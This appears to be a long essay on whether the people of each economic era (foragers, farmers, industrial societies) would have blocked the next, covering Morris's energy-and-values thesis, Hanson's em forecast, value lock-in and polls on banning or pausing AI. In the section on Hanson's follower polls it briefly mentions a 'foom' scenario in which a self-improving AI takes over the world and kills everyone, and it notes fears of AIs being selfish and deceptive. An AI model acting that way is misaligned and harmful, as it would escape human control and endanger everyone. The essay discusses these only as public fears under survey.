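# Would each era block the next, and what would that mean for value lock-in?

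## Eras, their values and the claim that each would block the next

Scholars who study the whole human past often divide it into three eras. People first lived by hunting and gathering wild plants. From about 10,000 years ago most came to live by farming, and over the last few centuries industry has replaced farming. An era, in this sense, is a long period with one main way of making a living, one typical rate of growth and a characteristic set of values.

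Most people alive today approve of democracy and equality between men and women, and disapprove of violence and large gaps in wealth. According to the archaeologist and historian Ian Morris, most people in the ten thousand years before the nineteenth century held the opposite views.

A related but stronger claim is that if the people of each era had foreseen the next one and been able to act together, they would have stopped it. The economist Robin Hanson has made a version of this claim. It bears on the future as well as the past, because people today may be in the same position as the last foragers and the last farmers, with another era on its way. If they stopped it, the values of the present era might remain dominant for a very long time.

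### How fast each era grew

Hanson marks off the eras by their speed of growth, which he gives as doubling times. All the figures are approximate.

| Era | Began | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | a million or more years ago | 250,000 years | 0.0003% |
| Farming | 10,000 years ago | 1,000 years | 0.07% |
| Industry | a few centuries ago | 20 years | 3.5% |
| Next era (conjecture) | within the next century or so | a month | about 4,000-fold |

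In the rows for foragers and farmers, Hanson measures how long the population took to double, because incomes stayed near subsistence and output therefore followed population. For industry, he measures the doubling of economic production.

The last row is a guess by extrapolation. Hanson (1998), in *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, fitted a handful of exponential curves to a two-million-year series of world product. Each mode of growth was about a hundred times faster than the one before. If the pattern holds once more, a new mode should appear within the next century. In 1998 Hanson thought its doubling time might be days, but his later figure is a month. The estimate is loose, and he concedes that it rests on very few data points. There have been only two jumps between human eras, a factor of 250 from foraging to farming and a factor of 50 from farming to industry.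 A doubling time of a month would make the next jump a factor of 240.

The claim about blocking can still hold despite a large error here. It requires only a successor era (the era that would replace the present one if nothing stopped it) and some reason to think that era's values would be different. Hanson's candidate is a world in which most workers are "ems", or whole brain emulations, which are software copies of particular human brains. According to Hanson's review, *Ian Morris on Foragers, Farmers, Industry, & Ems* (2015), Morris similarly suggests that a new era may start by 2082, perhaps based on brain emulation.

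Faster growth does make one difference, in that a single person could live through a whole era. Each past era lasted roughly seven to ten doublings. Eight doublings take two million years at the foragers' pace, and no forager lived to see where farming led. At one doubling a month, they take eight months.

### Why values change with the way people get energy

In 1982 Morris was a student on his first excavation in Greece, in a farming village called Assiros. One evening an old man rode past on a donkey while his wife walked beside him, bent under a heavy sack. When a student asked why she wasn't riding, the old man answered that she didn't have a donkey. In *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015), Morris sets out to explain both that answer and the students' surprise at it.

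His explanation begins with energy. A forager uses perhaps 5,000 kilocalories a day, counting food and cooking fuel. The most developed farming societies reached around 30,000 per person, and rich industrial countries use about 120,000. Each way of getting energy limits how people can organise themselves, and each kind of organisation works better when its members hold certain values. *Fueling Value Change* (Ranalli 2016), a review of the book, lays out the steps. Foragers move about, so nobody can pile up many possessions, and anyone who is pushed around can leave and camp elsewhere, which makes it hard for hierarchy to develop. Farmers have to stay by their fields, and they produce most when they divide up the work. The farming societies that won wars and grew rich were those whose people believed in rank and large-scale coordination. Fossil fuels then created so many new kinds of work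 that the advantage passed to societies that valued individual initiative.

In Morris's account, values can prevail without anyone choosing them. The Humanist's review of his book, also titled *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, quotes him as denying that energy capture ever "made" anyone adopt hierarchy. Instead, societies that moved towards hierarchy did better for most of the twelve millennia since the Ice Age. A farming village could keep a forager's contempt for chiefs, but neighbours with a king and an army would be more likely to leave descendants and imitators.

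Morris limits himself to ideas about hierarchy, which for him takes in politics, wealth and gender, and to attitudes towards violence.

The eras differ most sharply over political rank. Forager bands restrain men who act superior, often by laughing at them, and The Humanist repeats Morris's examples of the Paliyan in South India, the Hadza in Tanzania and the Ngukurr in Australia. Farming peoples revered rank. Morris finds in farming societies generally a bargain he calls the "Old Deal", in which some people have a duty to command and the rest have a duty to obey. Even rebels seldom questioned it. They usually complained that the king had broken the deal, and they wanted a better king. Industrial societies again distrust political rank, though they restrain it with elections and laws.

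Industrial societies have only partly returned to forager attitudes about wealth. Foragers own things individually, but they press anyone who does well to share, and they regard a large gap in possessions as wrong. Farmers accepted that those at the top would take much of what everyone else produced. People in industrial societies tolerate more inequality of wealth than foragers would, but they reject the idea that an elite may take whatever it can get.

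Gender is the one kind of inequality that foragers do not resist. Men tend to dominate forager politics, but wives leave abusive husbands without much fuss, and few people care about virginity before marriage. Farming societies controlled women far more strictly. Morris traces this to field work that required upper-body strength, higher birth rates, and men's worry about who would inherit the farm. Industry later removed much of the need for muscle, birth rates eventually fell, and the old justifications disappeared.

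Only tolerance of violence changes in the same direction across all three eras. Morris describes foragers as quite tolerant of it, farmers as less so and fossil-fuel users as very intolerant. Rough estimates put the chance of dying by violence at 10 per cent in a typical forager society, 5 per cent in a typical farming one and 0.7 per cent today. The forager figure is the least reliable, because ancient foragers left only bones and tools, and modern foragers live on land that farmers did not want.

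Values about political hierarchy therefore reverse at each transition. Foragers and industrial people could agree about kings, but the farmers between them would strongly disagree with both. This gives each era a strong reason to block the next, whose views on hierarchy are the opposite of its own. Morris thinks the values people now hold dearest will probably stop being useful fairly soon, and that people will then abandon them for the values of a fourth stage.

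### Objections to Morris's account

The book prints comments by four other writers, followed by a reply from Morris titled "My Correct Views on Everything". *Ian Morris. Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (Pitetti, 2017) quotes the main exchanges. Jonathan Spence, a historian of China, finds "a certain blandness" in Morris's picture and misses any sense of what living in these societies was like. Richard Seaford, a scholar of ancient Greek literature, objects that classical Athens belonged to the farming era yet valued equality among its citizens, and he rejects treating it as a mere qualification to Morris's model. He also suspects that Morris has read competition and efficiency, the preoccupations of modern capitalism, back into all of history.

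Morris replies that all scholarship is reductionist, so the only sensible question is how much reduction a given problem requires. His three types of society are "ideal types", which sacrifice realism for clarity. He dismisses the charge of ideology with a joke about the Wizard of Oz. Pitetti calls the reply flippant and thinks the types hide more than they reveal.

Spence's complaint does little to weaken the claim that each era would block the next, because that claim depends on differences between typical values, and a bland picture can get those right. Athens is a stronger objection. If some farming societies already held values close to those of industry, then part of the farming era would have welcomed its successor. Ranalli strengthens this objection. Trading cities such as Athens and Venice gave room to individual ambition and needed laws accountable to their citizens, so their values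 resembled modern ones long before industrialization. In much of Eurasia, herding peoples had also conquered the farmers and become their ruling class, and these warriors cared more for rank and fighting than the peasants under them did. (Morris leaves herders out of his scheme, and admits the omission.) What "the farmers" would have wanted may therefore depend on which farmers are meant, since a lord and a serf shown the year 2000 might well have voted differently.

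The philosopher Christine Korsgaard's objection is more fundamental. According to The Humanist's summary of her chapter, she faults Morris for concluding from his history that real values do not exist. She holds that they do, and that moral progress brings people closer to them. Morris, by contrast, suggests in his opening chapter that philosophers who look for one perfect system of values for everybody may be wasting their time. Ranalli, who does not fully agree with either side, thinks Morris confuses the question of which society is likely to win with the question of which one a person would want to live in.

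Korsgaard's objection gives a reason, which Morris's theory does not, to doubt that each era would block the next. If some values are really better, and people can find this out by thinking, then a thoughtful farmer could see that a world without slavery was an improvement on his own. He would have judged the next era by something other than his era's values. This leaves open how many farmers would have reasoned this way.

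The Humanist raises a different doubt, that professed values may be tactical. Perhaps nobody ever wanted to bow to a monarch, and people said they did only because it was prudent. If so, the values of the eras differ less than they seem to, and a peasant shown a republic might have gladly accepted it. This is hard to test, because most peasants could not write, and those who were sincere about the king left the same records as those who were not.

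Economists separately dispute Morris's claim about causes. Bisin (2017), in *The Evolution of Value Systems*, considers the book learned and well argued but its causal claim unproven. Morris's statistical test correlates the non-agricultural share of output in present-day countries with how far secular values outweigh traditional ones, but such a correlation cannot show which causes the other. Bisin adds that the same way of making a living may support several stable sets of institutions and norms, and points to the wide variety of institutions that industrial societies have produced.

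Hanson has a narrower doubt, about whether selection explains industrial values. In his review he accepts that it shaped the values of foragers and farmers, who had hundreds or thousands of generations in which poor groups died out and others replaced them. Industry has had fewer than a dozen generations, most of its people are now rich, and its wars have been too small and rare to cause much selection. The surveys also show the same people changing their values as they grow wealthier. He concludes that human values are conditional on wealth, and that prosperity lets people drift back towards forager attitudes. Hanson's *Forage vs Farm Future* adds that farming used religion, honour and similar pressures to push foragers into ways of life that felt unnatural to them.

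If Hanson is right, farming required foragers to live against their inclinations, so they had good reason to refuse it, while industry gradually freed farmers from pressures that many of them may never have liked. The claim that each era would block the next is therefore stronger for the first transition than for the second. Hanson expects the next transition to resemble the first, since in his forecast of an em world wages fall back to subsistence and competition is fierce.

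### The claim as a chain of five links

Hanson made his version of the claim in April 2023, when ChatGPT and similar language models had just given the public an unusually vivid look at one possible future and many people were calling for a pause in AI development. He thought their fear was mostly an old one. He argued that humans are culturally very plastic and that their cultures have changed roughly as fast as their technology and economies, which will probably change more than fifty times faster within a century or so. He concluded that people's descendants will soon have alien values, whether or not they are machines.

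He wrote that most people have always feared change and would probably have voted against most of it if they had understood what was coming. In his view, progress continued partly because they didn't. His evidence was informal. Over four decades, he had watched audiences feel vaguely cheerful about the future until somebody described a distant part of it in plausible detail. He also mentioned nuclear power and human genetic engineering as futures that the public saw clearly and rejected. He worried that the world might now vote to stop AI, then the next big change, and so on until progress ended.

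Hanson's wording is more modest than the claim that each era would block the next. He refers to most people and most changes, says "probably", and describes a vote, but a vote against a change does not by itself prevent it. Blocking means that people in one era deliberately keep the next from arising at all. Slowing or steering the next era does not count as blocking. A pause in AI development counts as slowing if it ends, but Hanson suspected that the pause he discussed would not end, because its supporters wanted AI to meet a standard he considered nearly impossible.

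To get from different values to a blocked era, five things have to be true:

1. Values differ between eras.
2. People judge the next era by their own values.
3. They would foresee it.
4. They could act together to stop it.
5. The block would hold.

The conclusion depends on every one of these links. If the eras shared their values, nobody would have this reason to object. The second link is easier to overlook. People who judge a new era by how well it feeds them, or who trust their descendants to know best, may let it come even though its values are foreign to them. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that researches careers and runs a podcast, Morris said that an ice-age hunter-gatherer could easily grasp the idea of an economy thirty times larger. He would find it much harder to grasp that getting there meant farming villages, chiefs, new diseases and the destruction of everything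 he held dear. A hunter-gatherer who cared only about the size of the economy would have no reason to object to farming.

The third link is that he would also have to foresee the rest of it, because people cannot set out to block an era they have never imagined. Morris remarks that writers of the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries who tried to picture the future mostly could not imagine even the right questions to ask.

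The fourth link can break even when everyone sees the danger and dislikes it. Anthropologists have long wondered why people took up farming if, as many believe, it left them worse off. Bisin highlights Morris's answer, which is that intensive farming destroys the habitat of the wild plants and animals that foragers live on. A band that farms makes foraging harder for its neighbours, who can't bring the old landscape back by refusing to farm. A whole region of people who preferred foraging could end up farming, even if each group made a sensible choice at every step.

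The fifth link requires the block to last, since a block that fails after three generations only delays the next era. Foragers would have had to prevent farming everywhere it could start, for as long as there were foragers.

A reader can find every step in the chain plausible and still find the conclusion unlikely. If they give each of the five links an 80 per cent chance of holding, given that the links before it hold, the chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. If they give any one link a 5 per cent chance, the chance that all five hold is at most 5 per cent.

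Farming followed foraging and industry followed farming, so at least one link broke each time. This is compatible with the usual claim, which is that people in each era *would* have stopped the next *if* they had foreseen it and been able to act together. Hanson's sentence about past votes is a conditional claim of this kind. Because the condition assumes the third and fourth links, the remaining dispute is mainly about the first two, which concern what people would have wanted.

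His fear that people now living will block the next era requires several further assumptions: that they will see it coming, that they can get every competitor to stop, and that they and their heirs can maintain the block. Evidence that people want to block an era is not evidence that they can, or the reverse. A poll might show that nine out of ten people dread the next era without showing whether they could prevent it, and a government able to prevent it might not want to.

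The two are somewhat connected, however. Hanson's *Staying Like Foragers* describes a belief he considers typical of foragers, that people must coordinate through norms and governance to keep dangerous competition from undermining their shared values. If he is also right that rich industrial people are drifting back towards forager attitudes, the present era may be unusually inclined to attempt such coordination.

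If an era succeeded in blocking the next, that would raise the possibility of value lock-in, a state in which the values that direct a civilisation stop changing for a very long time. But blocking and lock-in can each occur without the other. People in an era that blocked its successor might go on changing their values. Attitudes to slavery and to the place of women have changed enormously within the industrial era, without a new era to cause it, and some of that was value drift, meaning change that nobody chose. Lock-in could also occur without a block, if the next era arrived and its people then fixed their own values in place. To turn a block into lock-in, people would have to keep out the new way of making a living and also stop their own values from changing. Whether anyone could do this for long depends heavily on what technology they had for lasting control.

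## Thought experiments about voting on the next era

Suppose everyone in an era could vote on whether the next one should begin, and a majority could stop it. Before voting, they learn what life in the next era would be like, including its food, work and manners. This setup removes the problems of foresight and coordination, so the outcome depends only on what people want. Each vote covers only the next era, so foragers learn about farming but not about what comes after it.

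Voters might care about their own lives, how well their descendants will live, or whether their people's way of life survives. Most would care about all three to some degree, and the result of the vote depends heavily on how much weight they give each.

### Foragers vote on farming

Farming offers foragers some things they would want. According to the introduction to Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016), his forecast of a world of ems, farmers had more material comforts and more reliable food than foragers. But farmers had less leisure and less time for music and art. Their work was harder and more tedious, they shared less with each other, and they found it harder to leave their group.

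Some of this is visible among living peoples. *Contemporary small-scale subsistence populations offer unique insights into human musculoskeletal health* (2024) cites research on the Agta of the Philippines, who both forage and farm. The more time they spend farming, the less time they have to rest. Children in farming societies also generally start work younger than forager children.

Health effects are easier to trace over long periods because bones and teeth preserve them. When a young child is very ill or underfed, tooth enamel can stop forming for a while, leaving a permanent defect. *Stress indicators in past Mesopotamian populations from the Hamrin Basin* (2025) cites a finding that the frequency of these defects in the Nile Basin rose from about 40 to 70 per cent when agriculture arrived.

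Early farmers in Europe were also shorter than their genes would predict. *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation* (Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues, 2022) compared the heights of 167 prehistoric European skeletons with the heights predicted from each person's DNA. This makes it less likely that the farmers were short because they came from shorter families. *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming* (Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock, 2016) measured 407 adult skeletons from Central and Southeast Europe and found that growth suffered after farming arrived and took some 6,000 years to recover.

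Some diseases came later than farming. *The spatiotemporal distribution of human pathogens in ancient Eurasia* (2025) reports a search for microbial DNA in the remains of 1,313 ancient people. The search detected infections of animal origin only from about 6,500 years ago, with a peak about 5,000 years ago. By then farming was thousands of years old, so the first farmers may have escaped the worst of these infections. A forager who cared about distant descendants would still consider them when voting on farming.

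Wells and Stock (2020), in *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture*, offer an explanation for why populations grew under farming even as health declined. A body has limited energy, which it divides between growth, upkeep, reproduction and defence against infection. Farming provided more energy overall, but from a narrower range of foods, and settled life brought more disease. Wells and Stock propose that bodies responded by using more energy for immunity and reproduction and less for growth and upkeep. Women had children closer together, and the additional births more than made up for any additional deaths. If this hypothesis is right, farming gave foragers more descendants but less healthy ones. A forager who wanted many descendants could then vote for farming on the same evidence that led a forager who cared more about their health to vote against it.

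The evidence also varies between regions. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* (2023) cites a growing body of work finding that foragers and farmers differed less than expected in size, diet and infection. According to *Dairying and the evolution and consequences of lactase persistence in humans* (2023), people in many regions were getting smaller before they took up farming, so farming can't explain the whole decline. Wells and Stock point out that a skeleton with more signs of illness may belong to someone who lived longer, because some people survive for years in poor condition. They also believe farming increased the risk of famine, although Hanson describes farmers' food as more reliable. Both could be right if stored grain got a village through an ordinary lean season but not a failed harvest. Even with these doubts, the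 evidence gives foragers little reason to expect healthier descendants.

By Morris's rough estimates, farmers were also about half as likely as foragers to die by violence. But foragers tolerated violence and may have valued this gain less than people today would.

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi thinks most people would probably not have chosen to destroy the hunter-gatherer way of life, but farming could spread without their consent. Farmers get more food from a given area of land than foragers do, so farming societies had more people. As populations grew, the two groups fought over land, and the farmers tended to win. Foragers then had to move, die or start farming. After thousands of years, nearly everyone was a farmer, and nobody with Stone Age technology could have organised a worldwide refusal. The geographer Jared Diamond called farming "the worst mistake in the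 history of the human race". Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because no one chose it. It is his historical example of an "evolutionary future", one that competition pushes in a direction almost no one would have chosen.

If Assadi is right about competition, the spread of farming doesn't show that foragers liked it. His view of how they would have voted is less secure, because he bases it mainly on their descendants' welfare, specifically malnutrition and disease. But foragers who cared about their way of life would have had another reason to vote no, since they lost their hunting grounds to farming and chiefs rose to power. So a majority would probably have voted against farming.

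### Farmers vote on industry

Farmers would have much more to gain from the next era. Hanson lists higher incomes, longer lives, more leisure and more peace among the trends of the industrial era. For many parents, all of these might matter less than the drop in deaths among young children, which were common in farming families and are now rare in rich industrial countries.

People from past eras would dislike much about the present. The game designer Frank Lantz, in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, paraphrases several conversations that Hanson held about AI and changing values. In one, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues that an average ancient Greek or Egyptian who visited the present would, after the initial shock, see a lot of good in it, such as long lives, good health and nice houses. He thinks most such visitors would, on reflection, also accept modern values, including the rejection of slavery.

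Hanson answers by listing things that would offend the visitors. People no longer worship the visitors' gods, honour their family lines or respect their elders. They talk back to authority, indulge themselves, are more promiscuous, and care more about romance than about devotion to family.

Mowshowitz replies that much of the old behaviour was practical. People worshipped Apollo to get something in return, and they wouldn't mind stopping once they learned it was no longer necessary. Hanson doubts that people see their attitudes to marriage, family, war and death as practical. Mowshowitz's argument works better for a Greek who sacrificed to Apollo for a favour than for a medieval Christian who feared for his soul. If a farmer believes that people without faith go to hell, he won't trade his grandchildren's faith for an extra forty years of life. A mother who has lost four children and has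 never thought much about hell might accept the trade at once. Both would be judging industry by values common among farmers.

Besides religion, farmers might object to how their descendants work and live as families. Hanson observes that schools now train children to accept more domination at work than most farmers would have accepted, including frequent public rankings. Firms and nations have taken over many functions of extended families, and people have fewer children. A farmer who owned his land and hoped for a large family might therefore see his descendants' lives as a decline, even if they were rich. About half the voters would be women. Some would welcome their great-granddaughters' freedom, while others, who had learned to regard obedience as a virtue, would find it shameful.

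Many farmers would presumably want the medicine without the impiety. Mowshowitz concedes something similar about the distant future, which he thinks most people would like better if it combined greater prosperity with values closer to their own. A yes-or-no vote doesn't offer this combination. Farmers who expected to get the medicine some other way could safely vote no, but those who thought that refusing industry meant losing the medicine for good would find it much harder to refuse. The vote is therefore hard to predict, and it could easily go in favour of industry.

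### People today vote on the world of ems

In Hanson's forecast, most ems live in a few dense cities and work in virtual reality. Their surroundings can look as luxurious as they like, and they feel no intense hunger, physical illness or pain. But because employers can copy good workers, wages fall until most ems can barely afford to exist. Most are copies of about a thousand people who are exceptionally able and love their work. An em often makes a copy of itself, called a "spur", which does a task for several hours and then ends or retires to a much slower speed. Em society is less democratic than today's and has more distinct classes. Hanson still expects most ems to think it good to be an em.

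Voters who cared only about themselves might well approve. Ordinary humans would live away from the em cities, mostly in comfortable retirement, supported by investments that grew with the em economy. In his 2016 Slate Star Codex review of *The Age of Em*, Scott Alexander calls them "a sort of doddering Neanderthal aristocracy". They would be very rich, but they would depend on the ems to respect their property, as Hanson hopes the ems would. People without savings would have less reason to vote yes.

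Voters who cared about their descendants would have to decide who those were. If a thousand people supply most of the ems, almost no one else has close relatives among them. Voters could instead count all ems as humanity's descendants and ask how well they would live, but the answer is disputed. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing at Econlib (2016), argues that people would copy the most robot-like humans and treat them as slaves. If so, he thinks at least 90 per cent of Hanson's details are wrong.

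Hanson expects many readers to dislike the em world. In a passage Alexander quotes, Hanson grants that the core values of readers who want to prevent it may require them to do so. But he asks them to first look at the em era as its typical residents would, and to listen to those residents' criticisms of the present.

In the chapter *Choices*, Hanson says that whether the em world would be good depends on the criteria used to judge it. One option is the criteria that people normally apply to the distant future. Hanson cites 2013 research by Bain and colleagues, who asked people to evaluate possible versions of 2050. The respondents cared mostly about how honest, warm and caring people would be. They cared somewhat about tradition, equality and the environment, and little about wealth, pleasure, freedom or disease. Hanson suggests that people talk about the distant future this way partly to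 show others that they respect moral norms.

By this standard, the ems do surprisingly well. Hanson expects them to be more honest, agreeable and cooperative than people today, and their poverty would matter little. Voters might still conclude that people who routinely end copies of themselves can't be moral. The same standard could turn farmers against industry, since a farmer who cared more about character than wealth would give more weight to disobedient children than to hospitals.

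Alexander accepts that a world of happy ems is hard to object to on utilitarian grounds, which concern only how much welfare people have, but he objects anyway. The society in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* also has plenty of food and full employment, but Alexander thinks people value more than material security. He asks whether he may defend his own values whatever the consequences, even if they are provincial and arbitrary. A voter who answered yes would be voting to preserve a way of life.

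Alexander also distrusts the ems' contentment. Hanson expects that people will be able to make small changes to em minds, such as suppressing sexual desire. Alexander worries that employers would go further and give workers the equivalent of a permanent dose of stimulants, or control the reward centres of their brains. An em with such a mind might never want to do anything but its job. Voters who heard that ems were happy would therefore need to know what was making them happy.

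Some people say they approve of whatever their descendants will value, because their own ancestors were wrong about so much. Alexander finds this infuriating. He suspects these people imagine only values slightly more progressive than their own. He describes a science-fiction story about a society that had legalised rape and regarded opposition to it as bigotry. Readers were angry with its author for imagining such a society. People who say they would accept any future might change their vote when they saw the details.

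Hanson would apparently vote for the next era. In a comment at Econlib (2016), he rated several futures from 0, the worst case, to 10, the best. He gave a 2 to a future in which humans carry on without any AI until they naturally go extinct. He gave a 5 to reaching the em stage, and only slightly less, 4.9, if biological humans died out a year later. He stressed that his book was about facts and that his own values shouldn't affect its quality. The ratings show that he cares much more about civilisation's chance to continue than about whether biological humans continue with it. Someone who cared more about biological humans could accept his whole forecast and still rank these futures in the opposite order.

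### How the result depends on what voters count

The table gives the likely vote of people who care about only one thing.

| Vote | Own lives | Descendants' welfare | Way of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foragers on farming | Little at stake, since the change is slow | Probably no, unless they mainly want many descendants | No |
| Farmers on industry | Depends on how soon the gains arrive | Probably yes, if they count health and long life | No |
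| People today on ems | Yes, if they have savings and expect to keep them | Disputed | No |

Only people who care about their way of life vote no every time. Each era would therefore block the next only if most voters cared more about keeping their customs, beliefs and social order than about what the next era offers. Showing that people judge by their own values is not enough to establish this, because a farmer who votes for industry so that his children will live is also judging by his own values.

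### Whether core values stay the same

Eras may disagree less deeply than they seem to. In another conversation Lantz reports, the AI researcher Katja Grace distinguishes core values from instrumental ones, which are things people want for the sake of something else. She thinks instrumental values have changed a lot, while core values such as experiencing happiness have changed much less. For instance, she wouldn't mind if her taste in food changed, but she would still want to eat food she liked.

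Care for one's family is another plausible core value. A farmer who revered the king only because he thought kings kept families safe would have no deep reason to object to a republic that kept families safe.

Hanson, who thinks human values are highly plastic, replies that ancient people cared little about happiness compared with people today. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, on Overcoming Bias, he adds that most people who responded to him assumed future humans would share far more of their values than AIs would, but couldn't say much about why.

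He also doubts that people know which of their values are core. Someone might be unable to tell whether they want profits in order to be liked or want to be liked in order to make profits. Grace agrees that this is often unclear, but she thinks she can still reject some futures, such as one where nothing happens except that a number in a ledger gets bigger. That future would lack whatever she cares about, even if she couldn't say exactly what that was.

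Hanson then asks how abstractly people should describe what they value. Someone might want a particular song to survive, or hip-hop, or music in general, or just some complex activity that takes skill. He knows of no principle for choosing among these levels. This is a serious problem for Grace's argument, because the choice of level can decide the vote. At a high enough level of abstraction, foragers, farmers and industrial people all want their children to do well. But a farmer may believe that a daughter does well by being obedient and chaste and by marrying the man her father chose. If he saw his great-granddaughter living alone in a city, he would probably not see her life as a new way of doing well.

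Part of Grace's argument still holds. Parents in any era can recognise the death of a child as a loss, so even a pious farmer might hesitate to vote against industry. But a shared value doesn't always give people a reason to vote for the next era. If foragers cared as much about their children's health as parents do now, the poor health of early farmers would be a reason to reject farming. Constant core values would therefore make farmers less likely to have voted against industry, but foragers more likely to have voted against farming. People today would be divided about ems, who are happy in Hanson's forecast but have less contact with children.

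### Why later approval cannot settle the question

Most people in industrial societies are glad that industry replaced farming, and it is tempting to infer that well-informed farmers would have been glad too. But Hanson points out that each past era has felt its ways to be superior to those of earlier eras, and he expects the next era to feel the same. If people nearly always approve of the era they grow up in, then

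P(later approval | farmers would have voted yes) ≈ P(later approval | farmers would have voted no).

People's approval of industry today is therefore weak evidence of how the farmers would have voted. Someone who thought the vote could have gone either way should still think so.

A later era would probably approve of the change that produced it, whatever the earlier era wanted, because children learn the values of the society they grow up in. Groups that refuse a new way of life may also leave fewer descendants who would object to it. This selection would be much stronger among ems, because employers would copy people who liked the work, and each em would remember agreeing to its purpose before it existed. Hanson also tells Mowshowitz that people alive today wouldn't be here if their ancestors had stopped change. This gives people now a reason to be glad of the change, but it wouldn't have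 given their ancestors a reason to vote for it.

The vote of someone who moves from one era to another is harder to interpret. Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing researcher who also talked with Hanson, suggests that Plato might find the modern world disorienting at first but ordinary after ten years. Even if he approved of it by then, he might have voted against it on arrival. Hanson thinks that arguments seldom change people's values, and that people mostly go along with the world as it changes. If so, Plato might simply have got used to the modern world. But he would also have learned things in those ten years that no description could have taught him, and there may be no way to give a voter all of this knowledge without also changing his values. Since the claim is about people who judge the next era by their own era's values, Plato's vote on arrival is more relevant than his vote ten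 years later.

Whether later approval creates a duty not to block is a separate moral question. People who met the next era while still holding their own era's values would be better evidence for predicting the vote. Foragers who lived near farmers were in roughly this position. In *The Persistence of Hunting and Gathering Economies*, Svizzero and Tisdell (2015) show that some foraging economies lasted until recent times and that some foragers traded with farmers. They argue that foraging may have been the best choice for some foragers. Many others took up farming and intermarried with the farmers who had moved into their territory. Because the farmers were competing for the same land, nobody can tell how many foragers did so willingly.

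## What surveys show about fearing the future and failing to foresee it

How people would vote on the next era depends heavily on how much they care about keeping their way of life. No one appears to have surveyed people on whether they would prevent the next era, or whether they think people in the past would have prevented the present one. The evidence is therefore indirect and comes from polls of Hanson's Twitter followers, wider polls about particular technologies, and psychological research on how much change people expect.

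### Hanson's polls of his followers

Hanson (2020), in *Future Timeline, in Econ Growth Units*, describes 20 Twitter polls about the distant future. He asked how much the world economy would grow before events such as the first ems (brain emulations) or the first government for the whole Earth. He used growth instead of dates because people who expect growth to speed up, but don't know when, would give similar dates for very different events. If the economy kept growing at its recent pace, about a hundredfold every 104 years, the median answer would put the first ems between 2165 and 2181. The answers also implied a 12 per cent chance that ems never arrive.

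These polls show what Hanson's followers expect, but not what they want. Someone who expects ems in 2170 could be looking forward to them or hoping to stop them. One reader asked in the comments whether nobody else was terrified by a world government or by authorities who monitor 90 per cent of speech, and another answered that the polls were only about when such things would happen.

Hanson later asked his followers how likely and how desirable they found 16 scenarios for how culture might drift. In *Drift Poll Winner* he tries to fit one set of scores to each group of answers. The 529 answers about likelihood fitted well. The 943 about desirability had twelve times the squared error, and the best fit treated 18 per cent of them as random. Hanson trusts only the order of the top few scenarios, with "rational culture" first. His followers may have been guessing, or they may want different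 things, which one set of scores could not capture. Either way, people seem to answer less consistently about which culture they want than about which one they expect.

In 2023 Hanson asked his roughly 77,000 followers about their main fear of AI. Most respondents chose what he calls "foom", in which a single AI suddenly improves itself, its values change along the way, and it takes over the world and kills everyone. This answer can't show how much they object to changed values, because foom also involves sudden death.

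Hanson tried to separate the two by comparing AI with human descendants, whose values he expects to be alien too. Most people who replied to him still worried far more about AI, although he gave no count.

In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, Hanson attributes the difference to partiality, like favouring one's own nation or race. He noticed that people who feel more partial to humans also tend to expect human values to change more slowly and AIs to be more selfish and deceptive. He thinks it would be puzzling for the same people to hold all these views if partiality weren't behind them.

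A reader's alternative explanation is that many people think an AI might have no values at all. They might accept descendants with strange customs but regret a future of automated factories building cars for nobody, because the descendants would at least have values. This would explain much of what Hanson observed without assuming any prejudice against machines.

Another Twitter poll, about immigrants arriving through a portal from another universe, came closer to isolating values. All the immigrants were biological humans of ordinary intelligence. Some were very similar to people here, some cared only about their families, and some cared only about making as many paperclips as possible. In early results, voters were much happier to admit the ones similar to themselves. Since all the immigrants were human, values must explain the difference. But voters may have been thinking of their own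 safety, because someone who cares only about paperclips could be a dangerous neighbour.

None of these results can be generalized to the public. Hanson's timeline polls each drew between 95 and 175 responses from people who follow him, an economist known for writing about ems, and who chose to answer. They are probably more used to thinking about strange futures than most people, and many already know his arguments. More responses from the same audience would reduce the random error but not this bias.

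### Support for bans and pauses

The Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey has used nationally representative samples of Americans since 2021. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) reports that in 2023, 69 per cent supported banning sentient AI, meaning AI with feelings or experiences, and 63 per cent supported banning AI smarter than humans.

In late 2021, before ChatGPT, about 58 per cent of 1,232 respondents supported a ban on developing sentient AI. The 11-point increase fits the idea that seeing the future more clearly makes people more willing to stop it. But the surveys can't show that ChatGPT caused the increase, because much else happened between them, including a lot of alarming news coverage.

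A pause attracts similar support, although it is a much milder measure than a ban. Hanson quotes a 2023 YouGov survey in which 69 per cent of Americans supported a six-month pause in "some kinds of AI development". Someone could support this and still want advanced AI soon afterwards, so supporting a pause doesn't necessarily mean wanting to block the next era.

Later figures come from the LessWrong post *My hobby running deranged surveys*, whose author has paid an online polling company since early 2025 to ask Americans unusual questions. The table gives some of the results. Respondents not counted in the table were unsure or gave no clear answer.

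| Proposal | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Living forever in perfect health, with the option to change one's mind | 66% | 14% |
| Everyone free to work as they like and still live well | 51% | 25% |
| Cognitive enhancement for all | 42% | 19% |
| Space colonisation | 37% | 16% |
| Being preserved after death for later revival | 27% | 46% |
| Cheap, safe and painless changes to physical appearance | 23% | 37% |
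| Building AI that improves itself | 12% | 69% |
| Building superintelligent AI | 6% | 75% |

Each question had roughly 200 to 500 respondents, so sampling error alone could shift a result by 4 to 7 points. The polling company recruits people who answer polls for rewards, then weights their answers to match the census. Its terms bar the author from naming it, which makes the figures hard to check. Even so, a majority of 75 to 6 is too large for sampling error to explain.

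The rest of the table is evidence against a general fear of change. Immortality would transform families, careers and inheritance, yet two-thirds of respondents would choose it for themselves. More people favour cognitive enhancement than oppose it, although many are unsure. The strong opposition to AI therefore needs a more specific explanation.

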